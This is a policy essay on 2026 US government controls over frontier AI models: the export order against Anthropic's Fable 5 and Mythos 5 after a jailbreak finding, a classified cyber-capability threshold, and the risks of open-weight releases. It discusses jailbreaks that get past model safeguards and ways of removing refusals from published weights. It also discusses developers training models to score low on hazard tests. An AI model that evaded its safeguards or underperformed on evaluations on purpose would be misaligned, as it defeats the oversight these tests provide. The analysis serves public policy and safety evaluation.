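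Lutnick relied on the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. "Release" normally means that the foreigner sees the technology, but a Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code. The rule also does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

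The government's best reply is probably that access gives away part of the technology through distillation, since Anthropic had itself accused Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it should not make access to a model one either. The risk of distillation better justifies limits on bulk use than a ban on asking a single question.

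Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal basis was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". He also raised the free-speech protection that courts have given to published code, the issue in Daniel Bernstein's case in the 1990s. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it a week later.

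### Allied citizens and Anthropic's own staff

The military-intelligence regulation applies to a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied his order to everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But they knew of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

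*The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that this broad scope was mostly a side effect of the only legal tool immediately available. Export law gives the department little power over an American using a model in the United States, but an order covering all foreigners had the same effect as a complete ban because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. That explanation fits Sacks's account of the earlier conversations, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model rather than screen out foreigners.

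A separate reason to include allies is that Chinese users can get round a ban on China through a company elsewhere. Anthropic has an ownership rule for this reason, and officials already suspected one customer in an allied country of ties to China. This supports checking companies in allied countries, but not barring all citizens of those countries.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein noted that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Other American firms with foreign staff faced a similar problem. If an American bank's programming software automatically sends requests to Fable, and an Indian engineer on a temporary visa uses that software in New York, the bank may be giving a foreigner access without anyone having decided to. Greenberg Traurig therefore advised companies to check for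 indirect connections to the models as well as user accounts.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A user's location and payment card do not show citizenship, and the company said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic could perhaps have collected identity documents over several months, but the order took effect that evening.

### Whether Fable had crossed a threshold

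Both sides agreed that the underlying model was unusually good at hacking, but they disagreed about how much of that ability the Amazon researchers had managed to access. Sacks said their finding enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic said it gave no uplift specific to Mythos.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a kind of capability threshold, but it is defined by a product instead of a test result, so another developer could not work out whether its own model had reached it.

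Anthropic tested other models on the work described in Amazon's report, and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Those models included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5.

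If Anthropic is right, the finding gave attackers almost no extra help, because they could already run Kimi K2.7. But the company had much to gain from this result, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the tests. A few easy examples also don't show the most that someone could get from Fable by the same method. Anthropic replies that the finding involved only requests in Fable's "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. It adds that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

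Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, because Fable had only given the sort of help defenders need. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Nvidia had access to Mythos, so some signatories may have wanted their own tools back. Their letter is better evidence of how the shutdown harmed defenders than of what Amazon's researchers had found.

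Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable was not the only model capable of harm. But it could equally support restricting the weaker model, since a model can still do harm even if others can too.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Even strong safeguards can leave too much risk, but the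 department has not said how much risk it would accept.

Four House members from both parties had already asked for such an explanation in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June. They asked what evidence and criteria Lutnick had used, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether he had followed the consultation process for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler later said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

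Amazon's finding is an even weaker reason for restricting Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had many of the abilities that Fable's safeguards block, so a way round those safeguards gave them little or nothing new. Doubts about the users are a more likely reason. Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this suspicion in their conversations about Fable.

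### The terms of the settlement

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for some partners to use Mythos 5. He exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The controls on Fable lasted another four days.

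Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave three commitments by Anthropic as the basis for lifting the remaining controls, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company would:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for complaints;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

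The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The second condition gives Anthropic little protection, because nobody has said which circumstances would count.

Anthropic's own list of promises is more detailed. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, show them its misuse reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are useful, but most of them concern future releases, so they do not explain why Fable was too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. As late as August, Senator Gillibrand's office complained in its *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the two sides had negotiated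 the resolution "outside of public view".

The main known change to Fable was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish the rate. If users made 100 million harmless coding requests a day, even an increase of 0.1 percentage points would block another 100,000 of them.

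When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that could find the same flaws. If so, an attacker whom the classifier stops could get the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The classifier would then do little to prevent this misuse, while programmers whose harmless requests were blocked would lose the better model's help.

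### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The user gains abilities that significantly speed up even experts |
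| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The first criterion measures the gain over tools that people can already get, so it is close to p1 − p0 in the decision rule. OpenAI's novice threshold for biological weapons is less close because its baseline stays fixed at the tools available in 2021.

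On this criterion, the Amazon finding would score low if Anthropic's tests are right and high if Sacks is right. The scale cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows how to do so, by giving the same tasks to other available models and comparing the results. The government could have asked CAISI to do this before ordering a shutdown, or at least published a comparison afterwards.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that would probably have classed its own case as minor. The comparison with existing tools would also have a weakness even if a neutral body ran it. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model can find 10% more flaws than the one before. Every jailbreak would give a small gain over the previous model, but the fifth model would find about 60% more flaws than the model that preceded the first. A developer could check for this by also comparing each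 model with a fixed older one.

The proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model, so two officials could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to shut Fable down. Anthropic promises an immediate response only to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

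### Nationality as a substitute for distrust

Axios noted that Anthropic already blocked users in the countries Washington regards as adversaries, so the new exclusions mainly affected allies and foreigners living in the United States. For 18 days nobody could use Fable, including hostile users who had evaded the existing blocks.

Nationality is very weak evidence that any one user is hostile, even if most hostile users are foreign. Suppose one user in a million is hostile, half of all users are foreign, and 80% of hostile users are foreign. A foreign user is then four times as likely as an American to be hostile, but fewer than two in every million foreign users are hostile. A perfectly enforced ban on foreigners would exclude half of all users and miss a fifth of the hostile ones.

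The legal definition of a foreigner is also a poor way to decide whom to distrust. Under the order, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States could have kept access, while a Canadian there on a temporary work visa could not. Immigration status doesn't show whether a person intends to attack anyone.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June dealt with part of this problem by judging organisations instead of individuals. A French engineer at an approved company could use Mythos 5 because the government trusted the employer to supervise its staff. This test is based on more relevant factors, such as who controls the organisation and what it needs the model for. It would not work for Fable, which was for the general public. Fable came back with tighter limits on requests and no nationality test.

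Citizenship may still matter where a government can force its citizens to hand over what they know. Anthropic gives this reason for excluding companies under Chinese control. This risk would justify close checks on people from a few countries who want access to the most dangerous capabilities, but not barring a Canadian from a model that an American can use without showing identification.

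## A government threshold that is kept secret

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set a threshold for AI models' hacking capability, ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for early access. Both the test and the threshold are classified, so few people outside the government can tell which models are covered.

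### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and spies on foreign ones, consults other officials and then decides which models have reached the threshold.

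The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the release has three stages:

1. The government gets access for up to 30 days.
2. Trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, get early access for a period the order does not specify.
3. The developer releases the model more widely.

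News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but in the order they come before the release to partners.

The order is meant to give defenders a head start. It directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't list groups that developers must refuse. Terrorists and hospitals that are not trusted partners both have to wait for the public release. The wait is useful only if defenders fix their systems in the meantime, and open-source maintainers were slow to fix the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

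The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. Officials therefore can't cite that section to require one, but they can still use other laws, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested this and that the company had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

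The government restricted GPT-5.6 while the agencies still had until 1 August to produce the threshold and the framework. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) describes the process in those weeks as informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement effectively a licensing system, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar argument. The evidence that OpenAI felt threatened is circumstantial, but Anthropic had lost two models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to the arrangement. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president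 having this power without rules from Congress or review by the courts.

### The framework and who has read it

On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House discussed it with selected companies the next day but did not plan to publish it.

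OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already seen a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies often run these tests on real customers, so some users could get a model before the government has reviewed it, unless the framework rules that out. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the discussions, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

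The non-profit Protect Democracy (2026) sued four agencies on 1 September for records about the framework. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found but had to provide a list describing them. The table summarizes that list, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

| Records withheld | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
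| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The messages start the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the partial return of Mythos 5, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The list doesn't show which models the messages concern, and the government does not appear to have named a covered model publicly.

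The government says the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies proposed partners and officials approved them, a process that would favour existing customers. For example, a small water utility that had never bought anything from OpenAI might not have been on any list.

The government refused to release the records, saying that doing so could cause "grave damage to national security" and citing business confidentiality and legal privilege. But Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the framework itself was not classified, although the tests and the threshold were. The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court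 ruling on the government's reasons.

### Which models and partners it covers

The framework reportedly applies to state-of-the-art proprietary models. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that it covers only the best models from US developers and exempts cheaper ones. The order does not distinguish between open and proprietary models. Sources told Axios that officials and companies discussed open models on 4 August, but gave no details.

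It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. As late as 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Even NATO, which already had Mythos Preview, can't count on getting later models on the same terms.

The order covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends adding other dangerous abilities. It also recommends that the NSA assess models that companies use internally and never plan to release. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why assessing internal models matters, because it involved no hostile customer.

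### The case for secrecy

Publishing the test could help attackers. If the NSA's test includes software flaws that only the agency knows about, publishing it would reveal them to everyone. A hostile state might also learn from a precise threshold which attacks the US government fears it cannot stop.

A columnist for Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government advance knowledge of what is coming, which could help it with both attack and defence. A government would want to keep that private. But the NSA gets early access to useful hacking tools when it designates a model as covered, so it has a stake in its own decisions.

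Developers might also train their models to fail the published tasks while keeping similar abilities. They may want a low score because a covered model can take weeks longer to reach paying customers. Refusals alone can lower a score considerably, as OpenAI's biology tests of Astra and Rosalind showed.

These are good reasons to hide the test's tasks, but weaker reasons to hide which abilities it covers, how long a review may take or how officials choose partners. A hostile state would probably learn little even from a general description of the threshold, since OpenAI already publishes its definition of a Critical model.

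A secret threshold is also easy to change. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that agencies must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, presumably so that it keeps up with better models. The computer export limits of the 1990s kept going out of date. But officials could also update a public threshold quickly if Congress gave them the authority.

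### The case against secrecy

A developer that takes part in the framework can ask whether its model is covered, but only once the model is under development, by which time the developer may have spent a great deal on training. Officials share the threshold with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face review.

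On 9 September a coalition of more than two dozen groups from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026), the groups accept that some parts may need to stay secret. But they argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them shape regulation in their favour. Stan (2026) reports the same objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. If the framework covers only the best proprietary models, smaller developers may lose little for now. But they can't prepare for the rules that will apply if their models improve, while their largest competitors have commented on a draft.

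Outsiders also cannot tell whether the threshold is set correctly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. A threshold that is too high would let dangerous models escape review, while one that is too low would make defenders wait for access to harmless models. The public had some basis for judging the dispute over Fable 5 because Anthropic published its comparison with other models. Outsiders could not check such a comparison if the test results were classified.

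The government has also stopped publishing its own safety research on AI models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, no longer released its reports. The article contrasts this with the government's public release of car crash-test data.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that government-funded research centres check the standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is covered. But they already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

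Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving early access to his own party before an election and refusing it to the other, or holding back one company's model while a competitor releases its own. If either happened, the public couldn't tell. De Mooy says about 100 organisations have early access and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US standards agency, NIST, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Published criteria would let a rural hospital see whether it qualifies without revealing anything about the NSA's tests.

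### A public screen before the secret tests

De Mooy proposes combining a public screen with classified tests. Developers would use a published figure, such as the amount of computing used in training or a score on a public hacking test, to see whether to expect a review. The NSA would then use the classified tests to decide whether the model was dangerous. De Mooy compares the screen to the old limits on encryption keys. The comparison is imperfect, because key length could determine whether an exporter needed a licence, while the screen would only show developers whether to expect a test.

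Officials could set the screen low, since crossing it would not by itself restrict a model. Suppose that developers release 40 notable models a year and four are dangerous (these figures are invented). A high screen selects ten models, including three of the dangerous ones, while a lower screen selects 25, including all four. The government would have to do 15 extra reviews to find the fourth dangerous model. Those reviews may be worthwhile if the model could shut down power grids, but each could delay a release by up to 30 days. A queue would make the delays longer, and the researchers whom Rosen and O’Brien quote already doubt that government evaluators can keep up alone.

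Screening models by training compute alone would miss some capable ones. De Mooy notes that developers can stay just under a limit, use more efficient methods, or add abilities after the main training run with little extra computing. A public hacking test would catch some of these models, though developers could train models to score low. ExploitBench can't rank the strongest models, because Astra got a perfect score, but it could still separate strong models from weak ones, which is all a screen needs to do. It would make sense to review any model that exceeds the compute limit or scores high enough on the test, and to let officials call in other models for review.

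A screen would help developers plan, but outsiders would still have to trust the secret decision that follows. De Mooy therefore also wants a maximum review period, written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. These measures would not reveal the test's tasks.

Her most debatable proposal is that a developer may release its model once the review deadline passes unless officials invoke a defined legal power to stop it. This protects developers from endless reviews. But officials who found a serious danger on the last day would need a power they could use immediately, and the legal basis for using export law against a hosted model is disputed. Congress could provide a clearer legal basis. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional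 veto. In August it described two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this approach. De Mooy mentions another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing.

The administration has meanwhile relied on company promises. Six companies signed a separate voluntary accord in September. In early December they agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announcement did not include the government's threshold.

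### The European Union's public number

The EU AI Act has a published threshold that uses training compute as a proxy for risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The Act is therefore more flexible than a fixed compute limit, but still gives developers a figure they can check during training.

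De Mooy reports that the previous US federal threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and that California's SB 1047 and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act used the same number. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 a little over two years later.

The EU presumption creates duties for developers, such as testing their models, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from theft. It does not exclude particular users. A developer that fulfils these duties may still serve a customer in a country it distrusts, if sanctions and export law allow it. The American order affects users more directly because it determines who gets a covered model early, but the developer still decides whom to refuse after public release.

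## Publishing a model's weights gives it to everyone

Developers and governments can restrict a hosted model after it crosses a threshold because the developer controls the computers it runs on. The developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Terrorist groups, hostile states, hospitals and students can all download the files, and the developer usually can't tell which of them have.

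### What the developer gives up

After publishing a model's weights, the developer can't close users' accounts, monitor their requests or recall the model. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that for models with dangerous capabilities, publication creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

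A licence does little to limit who can use published weights. Moonshot AI published its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Licence terms can deter a law-abiding company, but a terrorist group would ignore them.

The developer can still decide who gets the model first. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks is a short head start, given how slowly open-source maintainers fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

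If the developer of a hosted model sets its threshold too high, it can add safeguards or close accounts later. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge the danger before release, including what the most capable attacker could turn the model into.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published its two gpt-oss models. Tests of the version it planned to release would have been misleading. On one set of biological risk questions, that version scored zero because it refused to answer.

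OpenAI therefore tried to build what an attacker might build. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made private copies of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests, then trained them to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not train a comparable model from scratch. On RAND's scale of attackers, $1 million is about the most an organised criminal or terrorist group could spend on one operation.

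They compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the others |
| Biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About as good as o3 on average, 3–5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 |
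| Professional hacking challenges | Worse than o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | No success without hints, and none for o3 either |

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish.

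This is a much better test than counting refusals, but it does not show how far below the High threshold the model was. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology. If ChatGPT agent was only a little better than o3, the margin was small.

Wallace and colleagues list several other weaknesses. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of real zero-day flaws. They used simple tools, and a more elaborate setup might have improved the model's performance. Most of the biology tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous work. However, OpenAI probably underestimated the other open-weight models because it did not give them the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

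The test also happened once, with the methods of mid-2025, while attackers can keep the weights indefinitely and apply methods invented later. OpenAI could have dealt with this by requiring a wide margin below High, but it would have had to estimate the margin, which is harder than ranking two models.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes published a joint evaluation of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes could warn defenders four days before anyone could download the model, but they had no power to delay a Chinese company's release.

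The main test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
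| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Exploit tasks in which the model could run its own code on the target, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it a way in. Because it made only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because it was deliberately built with a route to the target, had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

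A hostile group would lose less by using Kimi K3 than the gap between 17 and 28.5 suggests. The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but a group with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A group that can't get past the US models' safeguards may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is weaker.

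### How long a restriction on a closed model lasts

A group that is refused access to a closed model can wait for an equally good open-weight model. Several researchers have estimated this wait by counting the months between the release of a new open model and that of an older closed model with about the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, uses a similar index for hacking. AISI ran its own hacking tests on two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview.

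| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | Writing exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months |

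The last row describes a restriction that began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic may have reason to overstate GLM-5.3's abilities, since it competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and wants limits on some open releases, but Barry's independent estimate is only a month or two longer.

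Restricting a closed model therefore seems to keep a hacking ability from excluded groups for about four to seven months. In the earlier invented starting case, where a restriction averts 400 expected deaths a year, this delay would avert about 130 to 230. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so on this estimate an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027.

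If developers restrict every new model, excluded groups will always be several months behind. Defenders with access can then keep searching for flaws with better models than the attackers have, although the restrictions will not keep any particular ability from the attackers for long.

The estimate assumes that the lag will persist, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests open-weight models have been catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page instead shows an increase in its general figure, from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. The lag could also grow if Chinese laboratories lose access to American models' answers, which may have contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. It would grow much more if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing weights,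 as any of them could decide to do.

The group must also be able to run the model. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory. The group could rent machines or use a company that hosts published models. The host could refuse the group or close its account, but the group could then try another.

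Cost is unlikely to stop many groups from using open-weight models for hacking. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models that performed roughly as well. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so the real costs may differ. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000, which is well within the budget of an organised criminal group.

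A lone attacker could afford some attacks too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 each. People with only a home computer may have to wait longer for models this capable. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year.

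Test scores may also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are, though this isn't clear, because both kinds sometimes rely on code they remember from training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that the security company Irregular had planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and it would help much less with unfamiliar software. In Irregular's simulated attacks, which required planning over many steps, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months for this kind of work.

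Finally, the estimate covers only groups that the restriction keeps out. If half of the groups get into the closed model through stolen or fraudulent accounts, the average delay across all the groups is only two to three and a half months.

### The case for openness

In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has published many models, argued that wide distribution keeps a balance of power, although he made an exception for biology. On this view, a criminal with a capable AI agent is less dangerous if banks, hospitals and police have equally good agents. Wide distribution also prevents a few companies or governments from having capabilities that nobody else can match.

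Whether publishing a model's weights helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly each can use the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, who says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both might download the same model on the same day, but the hospital also has to test each fix and schedule it around patients. The argument that open weights also help defenders is stronger for a technology company that can update its software within hours.

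The argument is weakest for pathogens, since giving everyone the same biology model does not give everyone a vaccine. Zuckerberg's exception therefore seems right, but it is hard to apply to a general model whose weights are public, because the developer can't rely on refusals to keep people from getting the biological knowledge. The developer would have to keep that knowledge out of the model or not publish the model.

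OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. A stricter filter might work better, but it could also make the model less useful to doctors and medical researchers.

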